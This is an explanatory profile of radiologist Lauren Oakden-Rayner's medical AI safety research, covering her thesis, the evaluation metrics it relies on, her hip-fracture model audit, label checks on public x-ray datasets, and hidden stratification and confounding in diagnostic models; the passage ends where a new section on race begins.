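# Lauren Oakden-Rayner: radiologist and medical AI safety researcher

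## Medical training, doctorate and research posts

Lauren Oakden-Rayner is an Australian radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading x-rays, CT scans and other medical images. She also researches the safety of medical artificial intelligence (AI) and is based in Adelaide, South Australia. She has built AI systems that read scans, compared them with doctors, and examined the public image collections that other groups use to train their systems. She is best known for showing that a system can score very well on average and still fail repeatedly on one kind of patient.

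Her clinical training matters to this work because only someone who reads x-rays can judge whether an image shows the disease it is labelled with in a dataset. Many of the people who build these systems can't do that, though anyone trained in data science can spot an absurd value in a table of blood pressures.

### Career and posts

Oakden-Rayner completed her medical degree in 2007, according to the notice Jones Radiology published when she joined the practice. The degree was from the University of Adelaide, according to her undated author profile at The Conversation. She then trained as a radiologist in South Australia and the Northern Territory, finishing with a year of advanced MRI at Flinders Medical Centre in Adelaide. She became a fellow of the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) in 2016.

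She joined Jones Radiology in August 2017, with a particular interest in chest and abdominal imaging. She was already working on a PhD. She had also been an associate clinical lecturer at the University of Adelaide and an invited lecturer at the University of Melbourne, and had co-founded the South Australian Radiology Research Network.

The dates of her hospital post are less clear. AIMed, an organisation concerned with AI in medicine, calls her Director of Medical Imaging Research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in an undated profile. She gave the hospital as one of three addresses on a paper in the January 2020 issue of *Academic Radiology*, along with the university's School of Public Health and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), a research institute founded at the University of Adelaide.

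Dated sources document her affiliation with AIML better than her other affiliations. In *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (May 2022), the University of Adelaide described her as a practising clinical radiologist and a senior research fellow at the institute. Her university staff entry, last updated on 3 January 2023, lists the same rank, medical AI safety as her speciality and Public Health as her unit. In *A new breed of AI is changing healthcare* (2023), RANZCR called her a clinical radiologist, an AI safety researcher and a member of the college, but did not mention an employer.

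After that, the evidence comes from author lists. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, gives her affiliation as AIML in January 2024. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), published on 18 December 2024, gives the same affiliation and is the last dated record of where she works, but it does not include her rank. The last dated record of her rank as senior research fellow is still the staff entry of January 2023. She later co-wrote *CANAIRI* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Nature Medicine* about a collaboration on trials of AI in healthcare. Her post in 2026 remains unconfirmed.

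### The doctorate and the implementation gap

Oakden-Rayner submitted her PhD thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, to the School of Public Health at the University of Adelaide in November 2021. The thesis is about how researchers test medical AI before anyone uses it on patients. Lyle Palmer, Gustavo Carneiro and Taryn Bessen supervised it.

The "implementation gap" of the title is the difference between how well a medical AI system performs in those tests and what it achieves in clinical practice. Oakden-Rayner's historical example is computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots on images. American breast-screening programmes adopted it widely in the 1990s and 2000s because early studies showed good results. Patients did not benefit, and the software may have done some harm. She saw signs of the same problem in newer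 systems. Some relied on image features unrelated to the disease, some widened existing inequalities in care, and many did worse under external validation, which tests a model on patients from a different place or population than the one it was trained on.

The obvious remedy is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI system and compare their outcomes. A trial leaves little or no gap because it directly measures the effect of using the system. But trials are slow and expensive, and a company that runs one may learn that its product doesn't help. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell low-risk and medium-risk AI systems without such a trial, provided they monitor the systems once on sale. When Oakden-Rayner wrote, no high-risk system had gone through the agency's review. By May 2022, according to the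 University of Adelaide, the FDA had cleared almost 200 AI products for medical imaging.

Oakden-Rayner thinks clinical testing is urgently needed but "implausible" on the scale required. Since most systems would then reach patients without a trial, she asks whether better testing beforehand can close the gap. She focuses on what people can do, such as inspecting the images or studying the errors, and leaves aside technical changes to the models.

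The gap between test results and clinical results shrinks when clinical results improve, but also when an inflated test result is corrected downward. Her stated aim, to estimate potential harms better before use, is mostly about correcting test results. A hospital benefits from learning in advance that a product is worse than advertised, even though the product is no better.

Tests of the software alone are also limited, because in a clinic a doctor decides what to do with the model's answer. Brady and colleagues point out that radiologists may stop checking a system that is usually right, and so accept its mistakes, while those who distrust it may reject correct answers. A study that scores only the model will miss both effects, however good its data are. Better testing before use can probably narrow the gap between test results and clinical performance a good deal, but it seems unlikely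 to remove the need for trials, and Oakden-Rayner doesn't claim that it would.

### How researchers score a diagnostic model

Her argument depends on a few measures that recur throughout the field. Take breast screening, where Oakden-Rayner puts the share of women with a detected cancer at 0.3 to 0.7%. Suppose that 10,000 women come for screening and 50 of them have cancer. (The results that follow are invented for illustration.)

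A model flags 40 of the 50 cancers, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it correctly identifies, is 80%. It clears 8,955 of the 9,950 women without cancer, so its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears, is 90%. The remaining 995 women get a false alarm. Researchers report the two figures separately because a single percentage of correct answers would be useless here. A program that classified every woman as healthy would be right 99.5% of the time without finding any cancers.

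Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model might catch 45 of the 50 cancers, for a sensitivity of 90%, while false alarms double to 1,990 and specificity drops to 80%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, on the horizontal. In this example, two points on the curve are 80% sensitivity at a 10% false-positive rate and 90% at 20%. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes accuracy across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

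Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which women have cancer. A dataset records this kind of knowledge as labels, the answers attached to images, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Researchers train the model on the labels and score it against them. They can make labels in quite different ways. For ChestXray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the creators used software to find disease keywords in the written reports and discard negated ones. For MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 x-rays of the arm and shoulder, radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary reporting.

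Models can tolerate a fair number of labelling mistakes if the mistakes are random. Mistakes with a pattern do more damage, for example when one disease is mislabelled more often than others, or when errors cluster in images with a certain appearance. Such patterns are common in medicine. Oakden-Rayner explains that researchers usually take the test images from the same source as the training images, or at least label them by the same method, so a model that has learned to reproduce the errors is scored as correct. Its test results improve while its clinical results get worse, and the published figures don't show this. This is the simplest form of the implementation gap, and it can occur without any fault in the learning algorithm.

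### The plan of the thesis

The thesis has four parts, made up of six papers and short linking chapters. The first part covers data. Oakden-Rayner checks the labels of ChestXray14 and MURA by eye, then turns to hidden stratification, her term for when a good average score hides poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup of cases.

The second part is about testing. Its first paper, *Docs are ROCs* (2020), written with Palmer, addresses a problem in comparing AI with doctors. A doctor who answers yes or no occupies a single point on the ROC plot, and doctors differ in how readily they call something abnormal. Suppose a cautious reader has a sensitivity of 70% with 5% false positives, and a more eager one has 90% with 25%. Averaging the two gives 80% at 15%. But if both have the same underlying skill, they sit on one curve, which bows above the straight line between them and might pass through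 85% at 15%. A model that reaches 82% at that false-positive rate would appear to beat the average doctor while being worse than either of them. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a summary curve to the doctors' results instead, as researchers already did when pooling studies of diagnostic tests. The other paper in this part proposes the algorithmic audit, a structured search for the ways an AI system fails, their causes and their consequences for patients.

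In part three, she critiques explainability methods, which are meant to show why a model gave the answer it did, and objects to relying on them for safety. The last part applies the lessons to a model that detects hip fractures in emergency patients.

Oakden-Rayner is the sole or first author of four of the six papers, the last author of the audit paper, and the second of three authors on the explainability paper. Her doctoral project also produced 24 other publications that she left out of the thesis, including her work on radiomics, which extracts many numerical measurements from medical images to predict diagnoses or outcomes.

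### Supervisors and collaborators

Palmer, whom Oakden-Rayner describes as a mentor as well as a supervisor, was Professor of Genetic Epidemiology at the University of Adelaide in 2022. Epidemiologists study disease across populations, and much of their work is asking who ended up in a study and how the researchers decided who was ill. Oakden-Rayner asks the same questions about AI in her thesis. Palmer also wrote a 2019 book chapter with her on validation and study design, and worked with her on the hip-fracture study.

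Carneiro brought the machine learning expertise. The University of Adelaide listed him in 2022 as AIML's Director of Medical Machine Learning. He was first author of a 2017 conference paper from the project on predicting five-year mortality from chest CT scans, and he co-authored the papers on hidden stratification and hip fractures.

The hidden stratification paper also has two authors from Stanford University, Jared Dunnmon and Christopher Ré. It connected Oakden-Rayner with a large machine-learning group outside the usual medical circles. Stanford had also released MURA, one of the two datasets whose labels she had checked.

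Oakden-Rayner is linked to Birmingham, in England, through Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston. She first worked with them on the 2020 rules for reporting clinical trials of AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI Working Group, 2020). Her work on the rules suggests that she wanted better trials as well as better laboratory tests. Liu and Denniston then joined her on the audit paper, and all three contributed to a follow-up by Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024). *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examines how closely published trials follow the 2020 rules. In June 2023 Liu hosted and Denniston chaired a two-day meeting at the University of Birmingham to settle recommendations on bias in health datasets. Oakden-Rayner belonged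 to the project's working group of 23 experts (Alderman and colleagues).

Oakden-Rayner co-wrote the explainability paper with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in 2021. Ghassemi, a computer scientist listed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 2024 dataset recommendations, also worked on the audit paper. Beam had written with Oakden-Rayner and Palmer in 2018, when, to make results easier to check, the three urged medical journals to accept preprints, papers that researchers post publicly before peer review.

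## Studies that built and tested diagnostic models

Oakden-Rayner's first AI models estimated from a chest CT scan whether an older patient would still be alive five years later, rather than making a diagnosis. She later worked with models for detecting hip fractures and breast cancer. Over the same years, the tests grew from 48 patients to several thousand images.

### Predicting survival from chest scans

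A radiologist usually reads a scan to answer one question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. In *Precision Radiology*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) argued that the same scan also holds information about the patient's general health, but that nobody collects it. To test this, they selected 24 patients over 60 who had died in 2014, within five years of a chest CT at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. They matched each one with a survivor of the same sex and similar age, and excluded anyone with active cancer or visible acute disease.

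The team compared two ways of turning a scan into a prediction. The first uses hand-designed features, where people decide in advance what the computer should measure, such as the density of the spine, the texture of the lungs or the calcium in the aorta. A radiologist outlined seven tissues on each scan, and software calculated 16,210 such measurements, which went into a standard statistical classifier. The second uses learned features, where a neural network is trained on the scans themselves and learns which patterns help with the prediction. These patterns are harder to describe than hand-designed features.

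The researchers trained each model on 40 patients, tested it on the other eight, and repeated this six times so that every patient served once as a test case. The network classified 33 of the 48 patients correctly (68.7%) and the hand-designed method 31 (64.6%). Both accuracies were significantly better than chance, but the AUCs, 0.677 and 0.646, were not. *Automated 5-year Mortality Prediction using Deep Learning and Radiomics Features* (Carneiro, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper with the same design and number of patients, reported a significant AUC of 0.708 for a slightly different network. With only 48 patients, ranking a few of them differently is enough to make an AUC significant.

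With 33 out of 48 correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 55 to 80%, so the study can't show which of the two methods is better or whether either would be useful. The result does make it plausible that the scans contain information about survival, particularly since the matching had removed age as a factor, and age alone predicts survival fairly well.

Two other results in *Precision Radiology* are weaker than they look. A risk score built from five of the measurements divided the 48 patients into two groups, in which 87% and 8% died. But the team chose those five from almost 16,000 using the same patients they then tested the score on, and a search that wide will find something that separates so few people even in random numbers. The team also found 417 measurements individually associated with death at the usual 5% significance level, but about 800 would be expected by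 chance alone. The researchers attributed the shortfall to overlap between the measurements, but overlap makes the count more variable without lowering its expected value. The associated measurements did cluster in the heart, aorta and bone, as expected from earlier research.

In *Knowledge-based Analysis for Mortality Prediction from CT Images* (2019), Guo, Kruger and colleagues combined designed and learned features on lung-screening scans and found that features defined by radiologists improved a network's predictions. Researchers probably had less need to choose between the two kinds of features than it seemed in 2017.

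### A hip-fracture detector

Hip fractures suit this kind of research much better, because the hospital nearly always learns whether the hip was broken. A patient with a broken hip is soon in severe pain and unable to walk, and most have surgery. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017), a preprint on which Oakden-Rayner was joint first author, used a decade of pelvic x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Splitting each x-ray into left and right hips gave 53,278 images, of which 45,492 were used for training.

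The labelling was the most original part of the study. The team combined surgical records with a keyword search of the radiology reports, which gave labels that were about 95% correct. They counted a hip as intact unless a record showed a fracture, so most of the errors were real fractures that the search had missed. A model trained on these labels tends to flag such hips anyway, so they appear among its apparent false alarms. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the false alarms and corrected the labels, then the team retrained the model and repeated the process several times. She needed to review only 3,371 cases, 7.4% of the dataset, to raise label accuracy above 99.9%. The ChestXray14 labels had come from the keyword stage alone.

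The model's AUC was 0.994 on 3,354 test images. The comparison with radiologists was weaker because no doctor read those images for the study. Instead, the team estimated radiologists' accuracy from the original reports, giving them the benefit of the doubt where a report was vague. Some of those radiologists had probably seen a side view or a later CT scan before signing off. By this generous estimate, radiologists found 97% of the fractures, while the model found 95% or 92%, depending on the threshold. "Radiologist-level" in the title therefore means that the model's results did not differ significantly from this estimate.

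### How to average a group of doctors

Testing the model against doctors required a way to summarise the doctors' performance. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a review which found that, in at least 70% of studies comparing AI with people, researchers averaged the readers' sensitivity and specificity or used figures derived from those averages. This understates how well the readers perform.

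Suppose two readers are equally skilled and differ only in how much evidence they need to call a fracture. One has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the other has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 82.5%. The evidence can be represented as a number that follows one bell curve among healthy patients and another, equally wide but with a higher average, among patients with fractures. Each reader calls a fracture when the number is above a personal cut-off.

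The first reader's 95% sensitivity puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the centre of the fracture curve, and the 70% specificity puts it 0.524 above the centre of the healthy curve. The two centres are therefore 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.169 standard deviations apart. The second reader's figures give the same distance, with the two terms swapped, so both readers sit on one ROC curve. If a third reader of equal skill used a cut-off halfway between the centres, it would be 2.169 / 2 = 1.085 standard deviations from each, and 86.1% of each curve would lie on the correct side of it.

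So the fair balanced figure for these readers is about 86% on both measures, and a model that scored 84% would beat the faulty average but not the fair figure.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a summary curve instead, which they fit by treating each reader as a small study with its own counts of right and wrong answers. Off-the-shelf software can fit the curve, and the area under it can be compared with the model's AUC. The margin of error also reflects the number of readers, which most studies had ignored.

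The method assumes that readers trade sensitivity against specificity along a curve of known shape. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer consider symmetrical curves like the one in the example uncommon in practice. They fitted a curve with a different shape, in which sensitivity equals the false-positive rate raised to a fixed power. For the two readers above, a curve of that type drawn midway between them still gives a balanced point of about 86%. They also recommend a version of the model that allows readers to differ for reasons besides caution, such as having read different cases. Four or five readers provide little data for estimating those differences, and the area under the curve always includes thresholds that none of the readers used.

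When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed well-known studies, some of the rankings changed. In a 2017 study of skin cancer, only four of 22 dermatologists were worse than the published "average dermatologist". The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, against 0.94 for the AI model. The developers of CheXNet, a Stanford pneumonia detector, had reported that it significantly outperformed radiologists. In the reanalysis, its AUC was 0.77 and the radiologists' was 0.73, with a range of 0.66 to 0.83. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' results off published graphs by eye, so the second decimal place may be slightly off, though this hardly matters for CheXNet because the range is so wide.

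### The hip-fracture model against thirteen doctors

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the hip model directly against thirteen doctors, using 400 hip x-rays from emergency patients, half of them with fractures. The main comparison was with five radiologists working on high-quality monitors. Their summary curve had an AUC of 0.969, and the model's AUC was 0.994. The other eight doctors used ordinary ward screens and did worse, with AUCs of 0.943 for the three radiologists among them and 0.902 for the five non-radiologists.

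The model's lead depends partly on how the team scored the doctors. Readers could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture", or one of two intermediate options for requesting more imaging. The team counted only "definitely fracture" as a positive, so a radiologist who suspected a fracture and wanted a CT scan scored a miss. They did this because they hoped the model would spare patients the extra scan. When they counted "likely fracture" as a positive too, the doctors' AUC rose to 0.985, with a margin of error that included the model's score. The model was clearly better at giving a definite answer from a single image, but there is little evidence that it was better at seeing fractures.

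The sensitivity and specificity figures depend on the threshold used to call a fracture. The model gives each hip a score between 0 and 1, and the team counted 0.62 or above as a fracture. Oakden-Rayner explains in her thesis that they chose this value using the development images, to match the sensitivity of the best doctor.

| Test images | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
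| Adelaide, reader study (400) | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Adelaide, full emergency test set (4,577) | 0.62 | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| Stanford (81) | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, threshold reset afterwards (81) | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The University of Adelaide publicised the study in the first row. Its figures for the model match the paper, but it gave the doctors' best specificity as 97% instead of 97.5%. It also said the roughly 45,000 training images came from the emergency department, though fewer than half did. The best radiologist's sensitivity was 94.5%, so the model detected two more of the 200 fractures.

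At Stanford the model missed ten of 40 fractures. Even allowing for the small sample, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this would make it unusable there. Yet its AUC was 0.980, almost as high as in Adelaide. In the thesis version she writes that she has no reasonable explanation, and that a model which keeps its AUC should also keep a fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. That expectation seems too strong, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every Stanford image scores lower than a similar one from Adelaide, the fractures can still rank above the healthy hips while falling below the original threshold of 0.62. This doesn't explain why the scores fell so far. The new threshold of 0.0001 restored the sensitivity, but the team chose it after seeing the Stanford results, on the same 81 images, so the last row is probably optimistic.

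A threshold can also flag too many people. In a breast-screening study, *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, the preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Recalibration reduced this to 13.0%, still well above the screening service's recall rate of 5.0%. Recalls also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the x-ray machines, so a single local adjustment may not last.

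### What the audit found

The team then audited the model for what The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) calls "failure modes", conditions in which a system repeatedly fails. They began with groups defined in advance by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing alarming. The radiologists outperformed the model in only one group, subtle fractures, by 0.982 to 0.964. Help would be most welcome with these fractures, but the group included only nine.

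Oakden-Rayner next examined the model's errors. At the 0.62 threshold, it had made ten mistakes in 400 images, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. Three of the ten mistakes were in a group of six images showing abnormal bone, either from Paget's disease, which disrupts the bone's internal structure, or from a badly deformed hip joint. The error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall. This is an example of hidden stratification, because nobody had labelled these images as a group before she examined the errors.

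Three errors in six images are compatible with a true error rate between about 12% and 88%, and she defined the group after seeing the mistakes. The researchers accept that such findings aren't statistically reliable and say the purpose is to find possible dangers. That seems right, since a hospital could reasonably tell its doctors to ignore the model on patients with Paget's disease even though it couldn't tell them the error rate.

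The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find obvious. The subgroup results did not reveal this miss, because the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. As at Stanford, a fracture can score higher than every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the model suggested a possible reason. The model tended to rely on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a smooth curve that radiologists also check, and in this image the broken pieces happened to line up into a plausible curve. The researchers treat this explanation as speculation from a single case.

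"These findings, and risks, were only detected via audit," Oakden-Rayner told the university. That is true of the model's failures on the obvious fracture and the abnormal bones, which its very good average performance had hidden, but ordinary external validation revealed the drop in sensitivity at Stanford.

### Moving a mammography model to South Australia

The team tested their own hip model on another group's patients. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also worked with James Condon and others to test a publicly available breast-cancer detector from New York University (NYU) on images from South Australia's screening programme. They posted the results in 2021 and published them in a journal in 2024. The main test set had 469 women with cancer, 490 without, and 44 with benign lumps.

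One version of the detector used only the mammograms. Its AUC was 0.83 in New York and 0.76 in South Australia. A second version also used maps of suspicious regions, and its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The two populations were x-rayed on different makes of machine, which may account for some of the drop. The researchers then retrained both versions on South Australian images, starting from the trained NYU models. This raised the AUC to 0.82 for the first version and 0.86 for the second. When they trained the first version from scratch on the South Australian images alone, its AUC was only 0.66.

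Retraining therefore recovered much of the lost performance, but it required the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Condon's team could use them because NYU had released them, whereas a hospital normally can't use the weights of a commercial product it buys. Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, still rule out the retrained model as a stand-alone reader because of its low specificity. With sensitivity set above 90%, it wrongly flagged about 40% of the women without cancer.

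A larger and more varied training set might make local retraining unnecessary. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes this as still contested, with some studies finding that data from many sites helps and others that combining sources doesn't reliably restore the lost accuracy.

### Questions that stored images cannot answer

All of these studies were retrospective, meaning that the researchers ran the models on images from patients whose care had already ended. The hip-fracture results come from a network designed in 2017 and x-rays taken up to 2015, so they don't show how well fracture software performs in 2026. The model couldn't handle hips with metal implants, so the team excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hips, more than a quarter. The team also had no data on patients' ethnicity. Old records can also contain accidental clues, such as which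 scanner took the image, and *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, examines models that rely on them.

The thirteen doctors never saw the model's answers, so the study has no data on what doctors do when they disagree with it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues hoped the model would reduce extra scans and get patients to surgery sooner. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture have further imaging, and only about a third of those have a fracture. Archived x-rays cannot show whether a doctor would cancel a CT scan because the software reported no fracture, or how often that would be a mistake. The team named a randomised trial in a working clinic as their next step.

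## Studies that searched for hidden failures

The hip-fracture team had a radiologist to correct its labels, but many groups that train models on public image collections use the labels without checking them. For *Exploring Large-Scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), Oakden-Rayner assessed the quality of such labels by reviewing, on her own, about 700 images from each of two collections, ChestXray14 and MURA.

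### Checking the labels of two public datasets

ChestXray14's labels came from a keyword search of radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner drew 50 films at random for each label and checked whether each film showed the labeled finding. The share that did is the label's positive predictive value (PPV). She judged the films by a lenient rule, which accepted any finding that could plausibly be there, and by a clinical rule, which was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice.

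| Label | PPV, lenient rule | PPV, clinical rule | Creators' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The software's creators tested it on a different collection of x-rays, so the comparison isn't exact. With 50 films per label, most of her figures also have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Under the lenient rule, the gap for pneumonia could be due to chance, but the gap for an enlarged heart is far too wide for that.

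Oakden-Rayner thinks the main problem lies in the reports. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who asked for the scan. Better software for reading text would not recover findings that were never written down. The emphysema label was wrong for a different reason. In 86% of the films with that label, the patient had air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), not the lung disease.

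Some labels were also clinically unclear. ChestXray14 treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as separate findings, but a radiologist can rarely tell them apart from the film alone. The collection is less varied than one would expect from 112,120 films. The 7% of patients who have more than ten films account for 45% of the total, and many of their films are probably daily intensive care images that hardly change.

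MURA's labels, which came directly from Stanford's radiologists, were better. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 studies without seeing the original labels. The radiologists had marked 92% of the studies in which she saw a fracture as abnormal, but only 60% of those in which she saw degenerative joint disease, or wear-and-tear arthritis. The specificity for joint disease was 82%, but she warns that this looks high partly because each condition was uncommon compared with normal studies. The Stanford team told her informally that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

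MURA's creators had missed this because the 100 studies they reviewed were all labelled abnormal. They found joint disease in 35 of them, so the labels seemed to cover the condition. Their review could not show how many arthritic joints were in the studies labelled normal.

Her review relied on a single reader and on images whose creators had kept so few shades of grey that the heart often appeared as a solid white shape. But another team made its own visual labels for some of the chest films and also found that the original labels matched these less well than individual radiologists did. Oakden-Rayner recommends that dataset builders do this kind of check once, publish the results, and release a small test set that experts have labelled by eye.

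### Hidden stratification

A correct label such as "lung cancer" can still be too broad, because it covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the middle of the lung or at its edge, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), and published a longer version in 2020. They said it occurs when data contain unrecognised groups of cases that may affect a model's training, its measured performance or patient outcomes. Oakden-Rayner and Jared Dunnmon were joint first authors, and each did 40% of the work, according to her thesis.

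If a model finds 98% of the cases in a group that makes up 95% of patients, and 40% of the cases in the remaining 5%, its overall sensitivity is still 95.1%. Nobody will notice the poor performance in the smaller group unless somebody has labelled that group.

The team expected models to perform poorly on subgroups that are rare, badly labelled or visually subtle. They expected the same for subgroups that lack a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies the disease but is not part of it.

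"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to search for subgroups of images on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them in the test set, so the method can't find a subgroup they didn't think of. In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less labelling but depends on that person's ability to spot one. Algorithmic measurement uses software to sort the images into groups and identify the groups with many errors, but a person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

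The first experiment used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. The researchers trained a network on the broad classes only. Its accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole. When they randomly shuffled the subclass names, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance accounts for only about a third of the original variance.

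They then altered the training data. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures random labels cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, almost as much as removing three quarters of them, which cut it to 71%.

The medical experiments began with schema completion. The Adelaide hip-fracture model had a sensitivity of 98.1% across 643 fractures, but 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% for the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. On MURA, a model trained to separate normal from abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

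Rarity seems to matter less here than it did with the dolphins. The model found 95.7% of the rarest type of hip fracture, of which there were only 29, a higher share than it found of the cervical fractures. Metal implants made up 11% of MURA's abnormal studies and joint disease 43%, yet the MURA model did far better on the implants. Metal is bright and sharply outlined on an x-ray, whereas arthritis is often subtle and, in MURA, badly labelled.

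### Pneumothorax and the chest drain

The best-known example, found through error auditing, involved pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung and is easy to see on an x-ray. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. In ChestXray14, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed.

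Oakden-Rayner reviewed the mistakes of a public copy of Stanford's CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. She then labelled the test films by whether a drain was present. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At 50% specificity, it missed 6% of cases overall, 1% of those with drains and 15% of those without.

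A hospital would want such a model to find pneumothoraces that nobody has treated yet. The model scored 0.77 on those cases, but the hospital would see the overall score of 0.87, which was higher because most of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated.

It is less clear why the model does worse without drains. It may have learned to look for tubes, but small untreated pneumothoraces are also hard to see. The labels are also part of the problem, because only 60% of the films labelled as pneumothorax without a drain actually showed one, and the team apparently scored the model against the original labels. If the model ranks the mislabelled 40% no higher than ordinary films without a pneumothorax, their AUC is 0.5. The AUC for the real cases, *x*, then follows from 0.6*x* + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so *x* is 0.95, about as good as with drains. The mislabelled films probably look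 more suspicious than that, which would make the true figure lower, but wrong labels could still explain much of the gap. Testing the model on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax would show more directly whether it relies on tubes.

The team also tried algorithmic measurement, using a standard clustering method on the numbers the network computes just before its answer. It worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where the rates of joint disease in the two clusters were 12% and 8%. The pneumothorax success is modest because the researchers already knew about the drains when they checked the clusters.

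### Predicting fractures from the scanner

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, a 2019 study led by Marcus Badgeley, looked beyond chest drains for many other traces that hospital care leaves on images. Oakden-Rayner was the third of ten authors. Part of the study retested the Adelaide model.

The researchers used 23,557 hip x-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Their models could predict a fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about how the hospital handled the case from the image alone, all better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner and 0.79 for whether the request was marked as a priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture. Hospital facts such as the scanner and the department predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image.

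To find out what the fracture model was relying on, the team matched each of the 207 fracture films in the test set with a film of an unbroken hip. The AUC was 0.77 when the unbroken hips were chosen at random, 0.76 when they were matched on age and sex, and 0.67 when they were also matched on weight, pain and recent falls. Adding the hospital facts reduced it to 0.52, no better than guessing. The Adelaide model's AUC was still 0.99 in the same kind of test, although that test matched on fewer facts.

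The New York model was deliberately simple. The team shrank each x-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept ten summary numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the method preserved information about the machine and probably lost much of the fracture detail. An AUC that looks respectable can evidently come almost entirely from confounders, which are facts associated with both the image and the disease. The Adelaide result suggests that a more careful design can avoid this.

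Confounders can also mislead a doctor who uses the model. A radiologist who knows that a patient is elderly and has just fallen may count that evidence twice, once directly and once through the model's score. In a simulation, adding the patient's details to the finished score gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that analysed the image and the details together.

### Recognising patients' race

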